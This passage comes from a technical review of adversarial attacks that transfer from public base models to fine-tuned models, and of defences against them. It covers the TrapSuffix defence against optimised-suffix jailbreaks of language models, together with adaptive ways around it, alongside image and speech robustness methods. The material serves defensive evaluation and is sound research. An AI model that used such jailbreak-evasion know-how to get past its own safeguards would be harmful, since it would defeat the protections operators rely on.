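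No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, so the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks also defeated many language model defences that had looked strong in their creators' own tests.

### Counting errors

A specialised model may number its classes differently from its base. If class 3 is "sofa" in the base and "pug" in the specialised model, a tester who uses the specialised model's numbers in the base's loss will attack the wrong class. Another mistake is to count an attack as successful only when the specialised model gives the same wrong answer as the base. If the specialised model has no such label, the measured success rate will be zero. A tester can catch the numbering error by running unaltered inputs through both models with the labels the attack will use. If the numbering is wrong,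 the base's accuracy will be close to chance.

The choice of denominator matters even when every label is right. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, of which the target misclassifies 200 before the attack. Of the remaining 800, the attack fools the base on 240 and the target on 144, all of them among the 240. One experiment then gives four different rates:

| What the tester counts | Rate |
|---|---|
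| New errors, as a share of all 1,000 images | 14% |
| New errors, as a share of the 800 that the target had classified correctly | 18% |
| All errors, as a share of all 1,000 images | 34% |
| New errors, as a share of the 240 that also fooled the base | 60% |

The 18% is the clearest measure of what the attack did to the target. The 60% shows that the attack mostly failed on the base model itself, so a better attack might do much more damage.

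Tests of models whose answers vary randomly, including chatbots, should also state how many attempts the attacker gets. One of the thirteen defences misclassified even unaltered images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the model made an error. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an error, 20 attempts produce at least one error 64% of the time. For one randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

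### TrapSuffix

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, report an extreme case of failed transfer between a base language model and its fine-tuned version. Their defence, also called TrapSuffix, deals with jailbreaks that append an optimised string, or suffix, to a harmful request. The attacker searches for a suffix by swapping pieces of text to lower a loss that is small when the model starts to give the harmful answer. (This loss measures the distance from the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker lowers it.)

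The defender picks 100 pieces of text that rarely occur in ordinary writing, such as the word "String" without a space before it, and fine-tunes a LoRA adapter so that the attacker's search drifts towards these traps. If $G[v]$ is the estimated change in the attacker's loss from putting the piece $v$ into the suffix, one part of the training loss is

$$\left(G[v^*] - \min_{v \neq v^*} G[v] + 0.19\right)_+$$

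where $v^*$ is a trap and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the trap scores −0.50 and the best other piece scores −0.60, the penalty is 0.29. It reaches zero only when the trap beats every alternative by at least 0.19. Another part of the training makes the model respond to a trap with a harmless answer that isn't a refusal, so that an attacker who checks only for refusals stops too soon.

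Du and colleagues tested five attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 harmful requests each. The average success rate fell from 53% on the base models to about 1% on the adapted versions. None of the suffixes built on the base models worked on the adapted versions, and those built on the adapted versions had at most limited success on the base models.

The researchers calculated these rates using an unusual rule that counts a jailbreak as a failure if the prompt contains even one trap, because the operator could recognise it. They recorded 124 harmful answers, 109 of them to prompts with traps. If these counts cover all 1,500 attempts in the main test, 8.3% of attempts produced harmful answers. The Transfer attack produced 91 of these answers, succeeding in about 30% of its attempts, yet its reported success rate is zero for all three models. Counting prompts with traps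 as failures makes sense only if the operator blocks them before the model answers.

The same definition probably explains why suffixes built on the adapted models appeared to fail even on those models. Suffixes built on the adapted Qwen model succeeded on 51% of requests to another model, Yi-1.5-9B, compared with 25% for those built on the original Qwen. The zero success rate for attacks built on the base models looks more genuine, because base models weren't trained in a way that would lead the search to the traps.

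### Adaptive tests of TrapSuffix

Du and colleagues attacked the adapted models directly and also ran two adaptive tests, which is more than many studies of fine-tuned models do. In the first, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and avoided them, but no attack succeeded at any level. In the second, the attacker knew all the traps and searched for up to 4,000 steps instead of the usual 500, but also failed. The researchers conclude that the training leaves a rugged loss surface on which the search gets stuck.

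Both tests used GCG, the standard attack from Zou and colleagues, and only on Qwen. Against undefended Qwen, GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests, compared with 89% for the Transfer attack and 94% for JSAA, a random search. Adapting either of those two attacks would have been a harder test.

The test with known traps also used only 25 requests. In a related experiment, GCG succeeded on four of 25 requests (16%) against the undefended model. If the defence had no effect and four attacks succeeded across two groups of 25, all four would be in the undefended group by chance about 5% of the time. This is suggestive but thin evidence for complete protection.

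The longer search had not clearly converged either. The attacker's average loss was 1.190 after 1,000 steps, 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000, a fall of about 0.12 with each doubling. Du and colleagues consider this reduction limited, and more steps alone might never produce a jailbreak. But a loss that keeps falling while the answers stay harmless may also be a poor measure of the attack's success, like the faulty losses in the 2020 study.

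An obvious adaptive attack would use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful, and would continue until one is. This would counter the part of the defence that tricks attackers into stopping. Against the adapted Qwen and Llama models, every answer that AutoDAN, another of the attacks, counted as a success was harmless, so an attacker who read the answers would have known to keep searching.

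It is also unclear which part of the training protects the model. The researchers removed each of the four trap-related parts in turn, then every pair, and GCG still never succeeded. They didn't try removing all four, so ordinary fine-tuning on the rest of the data might provide some of the protection. The harmful requests used for training and testing all came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100, so the results may not hold for requests the model has never seen.

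### The earlier trapdoors

The idea of steering attacks towards something a defender can recognise is older. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted "trapdoors" in image classifiers, hidden patterns that attacks could easily find. A detector compared the network's internal values for each new image with those the trapdoor produced, and flagged the image if their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. In the original tests, it caught adversarial images almost perfectly.

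Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the basic version's detection rate to 0% without enlarging the perturbations. The detector scored 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, so it nearly always rated clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. The break was partial because Shan and colleagues then countered this attack by adding randomness and more layers to the detector. But *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) used a different attack to evade a version that ignored a random sample of neurons. The defence's creators confirmed that this attack worked.

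TrapSuffix's tracing has the same weakness. When the attacker knew all the traps, none of the suffixes contained one, so the operator would have had nothing to trace. The remaining claim is that such an attacker can't find a working jailbreak at all. k-Winners-Take-All gives reason to doubt this, because its rough loss surface hid its weaknesses without removing them. The comparison doesn't prove that TrapSuffix would fail, though, because text is harder to search than pixels: an attacker can't average over tiny changes to a word. Du and colleagues also limit their claim to attacks that search for suffixes step by step, and exclude jailbreaks that work by rephrasing the request. Within that limit, the protection may be real, but nobody has yet shown that it survives a strong adaptive attack.

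### An order for the tests

An organisation that owns the specialised model can run every attack itself, including those that need the private weights. A sensible order starts with the attacker who has the least access:

1. *Base-output attack.* Raise the base model's own loss and send the result to the target. This needs only the public model, or for language models, a jailbreak search on it.
2. *Feature attack.* Disturb the base model's internal values instead. This needs no more access.
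3. *Attacker-trained surrogate.* Fine-tune the base on similar data or on the target's answers, then attack the result. (The two test conditions in *TransferBreaker* correspond to an attack from the base and one from a fine-tuned surrogate.)
4. *Query attack.* Start from the best transferred input and correct it using the target's outputs. This doesn't depend on the target's gradients.
5. *White-box attack.* Use the target's weights, with many steps and restarts, and adapt the attack to any defence.

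The inputs, the budget and the definition of success must stay the same across all the tests. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should at least let the attacker send queries and know the architecture and training method, so the first two tests don't meet that minimum.

The weaker attacks are still worth running when the weights are available, because if one of them does more damage than the white-box attack, the tester has to fix the white-box attack before relying on its result.

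### Two models with the same transfer rate

The following two models are invented. Each faces the five attacks on 1,000 inputs that it classifies correctly without an attack.

| Attack | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base-output attack | 18% | 18% |
| Feature attack | 61% | 21% |
| Attacker-trained surrogate | 70% | 24% |
| Query attack | 82% | 25% |
| White-box attack | 97% | 27% |

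Someone who stopped after the first attack would rate the models equally. With 1,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 18% is

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{1000}}$$

or about 15.6% to 20.4%. This covers only the luck of which inputs the tester drew. With 100,000 inputs the interval would shrink to about 17.8–18.2%, and the models would still look the same, because the error comes from the choice of attack.

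The feature attack produces Model A's largest jump, so the base's output layer was the main reason for Model A's low transfer rate. Model B's results rise slowly, as expected of a model that is hard to fool, but its 27% is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Before trusting that figure, the tester should confirm that success approaches 100% as the budget grows and calculate the share of inputs on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. If the attacks succeeded on different inputs, that share could be well above 27%.

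An attack that never succeeds in a test may still work at a low rate. If it works 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent trials is $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%. A tester who sees none can rule out rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence, but nothing lower. With the 25 requests in the TrapSuffix test, the limit is about 11%. Lowering the limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials, and it would still apply only to that attack and to similar requests.

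### Robustness against a stated attacker

The 18% attack success rate makes Model A look more robust than it is. An attacker with the same access could have raised the rate to 61% with the feature attack, which requires only the public base model.

Suppose instead that the feature attack and the attacker-trained surrogate had also stayed near 18%, and only the query and white-box attacks had reached 82% and 97%. Model A's robustness would then be real but limited to attackers who can't query the model or obtain its weights. An organisation could honestly claim this, but the protection would end if the weights leaked or a public interface let attackers learn from the model's answers, even if the model itself hadn't changed.

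In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues trained image classifiers partly on adversarial images built on other, fixed models, then tested them with attacks from models not used in training. The worst of these transferred attacks raised Inception ResNet v2's error rate from 20.2% on clean images to 27.0%. Without adversarial training, the same model's error rate reached 44.4%. But classifiers trained this way were about as vulnerable to multi-step white-box attacks as those trained only against their own one-step attacks.

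The researchers entered the model in a 2017 competition in which attackers submitted adversarial images without being able to query the defences. It came first among 70 defences in the opening round, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. They then released it publicly, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The winner also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against some attacks. Another entry, which randomly changed the images before passing them to the released model, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted. An attacker who can choose among attacks will use the one that works best, so worst-case accuracy is a better guide than average accuracy, even when the threat model is narrow.

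## Training a specialised model to resist attacks from its base

An organisation that expects attacks built on its base model can train the specialised model to withstand them. According to the first-order formula, training can do this by making the target less sensitive to its input or by turning the target's gradient away from the base's. In the earlier linear example, an attack built on the base lowered the target's score from 1.0 to 0.04. Suppose training changes the target's weights from (2, 0) to (1.2, −1.6), which keeps their length but puts them at right angles to the base's. The same attack then leaves the score at 1.0, but a white-box attack still lowers it to −0.2. Shortening the weights instead would have weakened both attacks.

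### Training on attacks from public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defends against an attacker who downloads a public model trained for the target's task, builds an attack on it and sends the result to the target. This attacker can't train a model or refine an attack through repeated queries. The researchers reason that owners can keep their weights secret and limit or monitor queries, so training should deal with the attacks that remain.

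They treat the problem as a game. The attacker chooses one public model and one attack method, and the defender chooses a model to face them. In a simple version, the defender trains a separate model against each possible attack and picks one of these models at random for each input. With four public models and PGD as the only attack, the best mixed strategy gives the defender 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained on all four attacks did much better, with between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy depending on the attack. PubDef therefore trains one model to minimise

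$$L(f_t(x), y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(f_t(x_i), y)$$

where $x_i$ is the image altered by the $i$-th attack and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. Drawing one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as more elaborate weightings.

The defender also has to decide which public models to train against. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a public model had been trained mattered most. They sorted the models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, training for resistance to corrupted images such as blurred ones, and adversarial training with either a per-pixel or a Euclidean budget. PubDef uses one model from each group, except on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it uses three models in total because public models with Euclidean adversarial training were hard to find. On CIFAR-10, using up to 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by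 only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. But leaving out the corruption-resistant model lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, and leaving out the Euclidean one lowered it by 28.5. In both cases, the strongest attack came from the missing group. PubDef resists attacks from new models well if they were trained in a familiar way, but it may be vulnerable to attacks from a new kind of public model.

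The researchers tested PubDef against attacks built with 11 methods on each of 24 public models. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, under the most damaging of these 264 combinations.

| Training of the target | Clean images | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

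PubDef trained on only three of the 264 combinations, and its accuracy on those three was 70.6%, so most of the protection carried over to unfamiliar attacks. But the 63.0% figure is for an attacker who uses the same combination on every image. An attacker who can try several combinations on each image would probably do better.

PubDef gives no protection against an attacker who has its weights, since PGD with enough steps lowered its accuracy to 0%. It is also vulnerable to query-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries per image lowered PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for a model with white-box adversarial training. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly above the other model's 78.9% with the same noise, but lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attacker might average out the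 noise by repeating queries, so this defence needs testing against an adaptive attack.

The assumption that the attacker can't train anything is harder to defend for a specialised model. Sitawarin and colleagues justify it partly by supposing that no suitable training data are public, but an attacker who has the base model needs far less data to fine-tune it than to train a surrogate from scratch. PubDef's experiments also use public models for the same task, and don't test a target against attacks from the model it was built from.

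### The parts of TransferBreaker

TransferBreaker does test this. Nafez and colleagues designed it for speech recognisers fine-tuned from public models, and it has three components.

*Base adversarial fine-tuning* builds perturbations on the frozen base model and trains the target to transcribe the altered recordings correctly. Standard adversarial fine-tuning builds the perturbations on the target itself, and rebuilds them as the target changes. The difference is easiest to see in the first-order approximation. If $g_t$ is the target's input gradient, the two methods minimise roughly

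$$\text{standard: } L_t + \epsilon\,\|g_t\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{base: } L_t + \epsilon\; g_t \cdot u_b$$

averaged over the training data, where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and $u_b$ is the direction of the attack on the base. Standard adversarial fine-tuning has to make the target less sensitive in every direction. Base adversarial fine-tuning only has to make it less sensitive along $u_b$, which is an easier task. Nafez and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a speech recogniser has to produce a long sequence from a large vocabulary and may have no capacity to spare for attacks that nobody can build. The drawback is that the second expression also falls when $g_t$ merely turns away from $u_b$, as in the linear example.

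*HybridGrad* addresses this drawback. It scales the gradients of both models to the same size, then mixes them to build perturbations. At step $j$ of $n$, the target's gradient has weight $0.5\,j/n$ and the base's gradient has the rest. Over the ten steps used in training, the base's share falls from 95% to 50%. The perturbations work against both models, so differing from the base isn't enough to protect the target.

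The third component, *latent Jacobian regularisation*, acts on internal features. It penalises the distance between the features $h_t$ that the target computes for an altered recording and the features $h_b$ that the frozen base computes for the clean one. The complete loss is

$$L(f_t(x), y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta), y) + 2.5\,\frac{1}{d}\left\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\right\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the number of feature values. For each training step, a virtual coin toss decides whether $\delta$ comes from the base alone or from HybridGrad. Using both every time nearly doubled the training time and lowered the word error rate under attack by only 0.4 points in one test.

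For Whisper Medium in Polish, tying the target to the base's features reduced errors under attack more than tying it to its own clean features, even though the attacker knows the base. The word error rate was 28.4% without the penalty, 26.6% with the target's own features as the reference and 24.2% with the base's. The penalty also cut the squared shift that the perturbation caused in the features to about a third. So the target's features remained close to the base's for clean speech but responded less to the attack.

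### Attacks from the base on speech recognisers

Nafez and colleagues tested four base models (two versions of Whisper, Wav2Vec2 and MMS) in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of training speech per language. The attacker used the base model to build each perturbation. These word error rates are averages over the twelve combinations of model and language.

| How the target was fine-tuned | Clean speech | Attack from the base | Increase |
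|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% | 76.2 points |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% | 22.5 points |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 8.9 points |

An error rate of 92.6% makes a transcript useless, and the failure isn't always obvious to a reader. In one Portuguese example, Whisper transcribed a sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit for volunteer subtitlers, followed by thanks for watching. Wav2Vec2 and MMS tended to break words into malformed fragments instead.

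Ordinary fine-tuning on more data hardly helped. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper Medium and Wav2Vec2 on up to 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the word error rate under attack by only four or five points, to about 82%. This is stronger evidence than most against the idea that enough fine-tuning removes the weaknesses a model inherits from its base, though the models made only one pass through the data and both bases had already learned some Polish. Fine-tuning on a language or task new to the base might change the model more.

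The 92.6% is alarming even without the paper's further claim that attacks from the base are nearly as strong as white-box attacks. The paper's white-box comparison doesn't include an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and uses the transfer results as a lower bound on how well white-box attacks would work against one.

TransferBreaker's result held when Nafez and colleagues tried seven other attacks from the base, including one that amplifies the disturbance in the encoder's features and several designed to transfer well. The largest increase over their usual attack was 3.6 points, from PGD with 1,000 steps on Whisper Medium in Portuguese. Training on adversarial speech also helped a little with ordinary noise. Babble noise raised the word error rates of the Polish TransferBreaker models by 1.2 to 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 10.4 for models with ordinary fine-tuning.

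### How the gain changes with a better surrogate

Nafez and colleagues' stronger attacker knows the defence and uses it to train a surrogate model. The attacker's data were audiobook recordings, while the target was trained on short sentences read by volunteers. The table gives word error rates for Whisper Medium in Polish, with a dash where no figure was published.

| How the target was fine-tuned | Clean | Attack from the base | Attack from the trained surrogate | White-box attack |
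|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attacks only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Base attacks and feature penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% | – |
| Base attacks and HybridGrad | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% | – |
| All three (TransferBreaker) | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |

The second version has the lowest error rates on both clean speech and attacks from the base, so a tester who used only the base would choose it. But attacks from the trained surrogate raise its error rate to 56.6%, over 12 points higher than TransferBreaker's. HybridGrad makes the result against the base worse and the result against the surrogate much better, so testing only against the base would make the most useful component look harmful.

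Training only on base attacks also gave the model some robustness to white-box attacks. Its white-box error rate was 65.8%, as the table shows, whereas a white-box attack on the ordinarily fine-tuned model could have reached at least 86.7%, the error rate under attack from the base. Standard adversarial fine-tuning gave a lower white-box error rate, 57.0%, but a much higher error rate under attack from the base, 44.0% compared with 22.4%. Much of the advantage of training on base attacks must therefore come from reduced alignment with the base, which an attacker can get around by training a closer surrogate.

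TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning also shrinks when the attack isn't built on the base. Across the six combinations of three models and two languages in the surrogate test, its average error rate was about 14 points lower under attack from the base, but only 1.9 points lower under attack from the surrogate (43.1% compared with 45.0%). Under white-box attack, the two methods were within 0.6 points in all four cases tested. Nafez and colleagues trained each model once and give no error bars, so the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance. TransferBreaker seems to provide about the same general robustness as standard adversarial fine-tuning, but much more robustness against attackers who have only the base.

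That general robustness is limited. The white-box attack ran for 50 steps, and a longer attack might raise the 57.5% further. Attacking six saved versions of the surrogate at once raised the error rate on the Polish Whisper model from 44.1% to 46.4%.

The researchers also measured how much the attacker gains from the target's own training data. They trained a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random seed.

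| What the attacker builds the attack on | Whisper, Polish | Wav2Vec2, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | Wav2Vec2, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Surrogate trained on other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate trained on the target's data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Keeping the training data private improved resistance by about 4.5 points in every case, and keeping the weights private added another 8 or 9. Resistance fell the most, by 16 to 23 points, when the attacker trained any surrogate at all. Keeping its data secret therefore gives an organisation some protection, but much less than the figures for attacks from the base suggest.

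### Starting from a robust base

Instead of adding robustness during fine-tuning, an organisation can choose a base that already has it. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out when a new output layer inherits the robustness of the features beneath it. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features and $W_j$ the output layer's weights for class $j$, so that the score $f(x)_j$ is $W_j \cdot \phi(x)$. An attack that moves the features by $r$ changes the correct class's lead over class $j$ by $(W_y - W_j) \cdot r$, which can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The prediction is therefore safe if every allowed perturbation satisfies

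$$\left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\right\|_2 \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\left\|W_y - W_j\right\|_2}$$

If the correct class scores 2 points higher than the only other class, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 4, the features can move by up to 0.5 without changing the prediction.

This guarantee covers white-box attacks because it allows for the worst perturbation within the budget. The left side doesn't involve labels or the new output layer, so an organisation can estimate it on its own images before training anything. To do this, it runs a feature attack on the base and records how far the features move. The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the estimate can be too optimistic.

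Nern and colleagues also proved that the average rise in loss under attack is at most a constant times the average of the largest feature movements. The constant grows with the size of the output layer's weights, which suggests keeping them small. They tested this with two adversarially trained base models, adding a new output layer for each of three tasks. For the base trained on ImageNet, the results were:

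| New task | Average feature movement | Rise in loss under attack | Rise with a penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 2.75 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothes) | 53.2 | 9.4 | 7.3 |

The same features moved nearly twenty times as far on the clothing images as on the photographs. A base's resistance to attacks on its own kind of data may therefore carry over only slightly to a very different task. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, almost no test image met the condition for guaranteed safety, and accuracy under attack was far below clean accuracy. The researchers think the cause is the large difference between ImageNet's photographs and these low-resolution images. The second base, trained on the small images of CIFAR-100, did better on both tasks, where loss rose by 0.74 and 0.80.

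The guarantee is also conservative. In the six combinations of base and task, the bound on the average loss was 12 to 55 times the measured rise, and some images that failed the condition still resisted the attack. The guarantee is more useful for comparing candidate bases on the organisation's own data than for predicting an error rate. It applies to the features of the finished model. Full fine-tuning changes those features, so the organisation would have to measure them again afterwards.

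### Robust models as surrogates

The drawback of a robust public base is that attackers can download it too. *Defense That Attacks* examined how well adversarially trained image classifiers serve as surrogates. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa adversarially trained 36 architectures, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight mostly larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet images using an attack that averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of each image. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on all the altered images, where lower accuracy means better transfer.

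| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained targets appear to resist transfer better than ordinary models do when the attacks come only from ordinary surrogates. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates reverse that result. The targets' weights and the budget are the same in both tests, so the 48.1% reflects only apparent robustness.

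The researchers attribute the difference to the image features each model uses. In a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Other models probably rely on those parts too, so disturbing them affects more models. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother models make better surrogates, but a handful of pictures can't establish the cause.

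The paper's warning that adversarial training could make models in general less safe needs qualifying, because the attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. A white-box PGD attack at 5/255 cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained DenseNet121 from 63.5% to 8.1%, so these models have little robustness left at 16/255. The experiment doesn't show how well attacks between them would work at 2/255, and it didn't include a base model and models derived from it.

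A robust public base may help the attacker by being a better surrogate than an ordinary model, even if it also helps the target by passing on robust features. An organisation with a robust base would therefore need to test which effect is stronger. Nern and colleagues' guarantee holds whichever surrogate the attacker uses, but only for perturbations within its budget and images that meet the condition.

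### Training models to differ

Another family of defences trains several models to have different weaknesses and combines their answers, so that an attack that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. In *DVERGE* (2020), each model learns from images that mislead the others. To make one, take an image $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and alter it slightly until another model's internal features resemble those of an unrelated image. As *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out, model $i$ then minimises

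$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j \ne i} L\left(f_i(\tilde{x}_j), y_s\right)\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the image altered to mislead model $j$. If a picture of a car has features that model $j$ associates with dogs, model $i$ still has to answer "car".

This loss has the same loophole as base adversarial fine-tuning, because model $i$ can lower it either by becoming less sensitive or by relying on different fragile features from model $j$. TRS, which Yang, Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets both factors of the first-order formula. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, it penalises the cosine similarity between the models' gradients and the length of each gradient.

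Reducing the alignment between models' gradients gives limited protection on its own, even if the gradients end up at right angles to one another. An attacker who knows three such gradients can scale them to equal length, add them and step in the direction of the sum. Under a Euclidean budget, this does $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 58%, of the white-box damage to each model. Making the budget 1.73 times as large raises the damage to each model to the full white-box level at the original budget. Shorter gradients would directly weaken the attack on each model.

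Sitawarin and colleagues combined both defences with adversarial training and tested them against the same 264 transfer attacks as PubDef. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack was 59.6% for DVERGE, 66.7% for TRS and 68.8% for a single model with white-box adversarial training. The single model was the most robust public one with PubDef's architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, but it gives no sign that diversity helped much. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the strongest attack was 39.1% for TRS and 32.8% for the single model, but TRS was about five points less accurate on clean images. DVERGE didn't train properly on CIFAR-100 and reached only 6.3% on clean images.

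These methods make the models differ from one another, but not necessarily from a public base. An organisation could treat the frozen base as one of the models and train the specialised one to differ from it. That would come close to base adversarial fine-tuning, and the jump from 22.4% to 57.6% in the speech experiment suggests that a trained surrogate might weaken the defence.

### Clean accuracy and computing time

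Some of the defences have considerably larger drawbacks than others. The figures below come from different tasks, so they can be compared only within the same task.

| Defence and task | Clean performance without and with it | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial training, ImageNet | 80.4% and 63.0% accuracy | 50 units |
| PubDef, ImageNet | 80.4% and 78.6% accuracy | 26 units |
| TRS with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% and 86.9% accuracy | Several models |
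| Standard adversarial fine-tuning, speech | 16.4% and 20.3% word errors | 7 times ordinary fine-tuning |
| TransferBreaker, speech | 16.4% and 18.9% word errors | 12 to 13 times ordinary fine-tuning |

PubDef takes less time because its surrogates don't change, so the defender can build the adversarial images once and reuse them for every later model. Building them takes 16 units, where a unit is the time for one pass of white-box adversarial training through the data. TransferBreaker can't reuse images made with HybridGrad, because HybridGrad uses the target's current gradient.

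The two defences designed to resist attacks from public models lost less clean accuracy than the general methods they were compared with. PubDef lost 1.8 points, compared with 17.4 for the general method, but it had no white-box robustness. TransferBreaker lost 2.5 points, compared with 3.9 for standard adversarial fine-tuning, and was equally robust under white-box attack, so for speech the general method has little advantage beyond its shorter training time.

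With a robust base model, someone else has already done the adversarial training, and adding an output layer takes no more work than usual. However, the organisation starts with a less accurate model. Nafez and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 77.0% for the best robust ImageNet models, compared with about 87.8% for the best ordinary ones.

Cleaning the audio before recognition avoids retraining, but it worked poorly in Nafez and colleagues' tests. For Whisper Medium in Polish, a diffusion-based purifier, which generates a cleaned-up version of the recording, raised the word error rate on clean speech to 23.1%, and the rate under attack was still 51.8%. An ordinary denoiser did less harm to recognition of clean speech, but the error rate under attack was still 64.2%.

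TransferBreaker requires a moderate amount of computation from a defender. Training Whisper Medium on 30 hours of speech took about 21 hours on one consumer graphics card. But an attacker can use the same published procedure to train a surrogate, which would also take about a day with a similar amount of public speech. In the Polish test, an attack from such a surrogate raised the word error rate from 24.2% to 44.1%.
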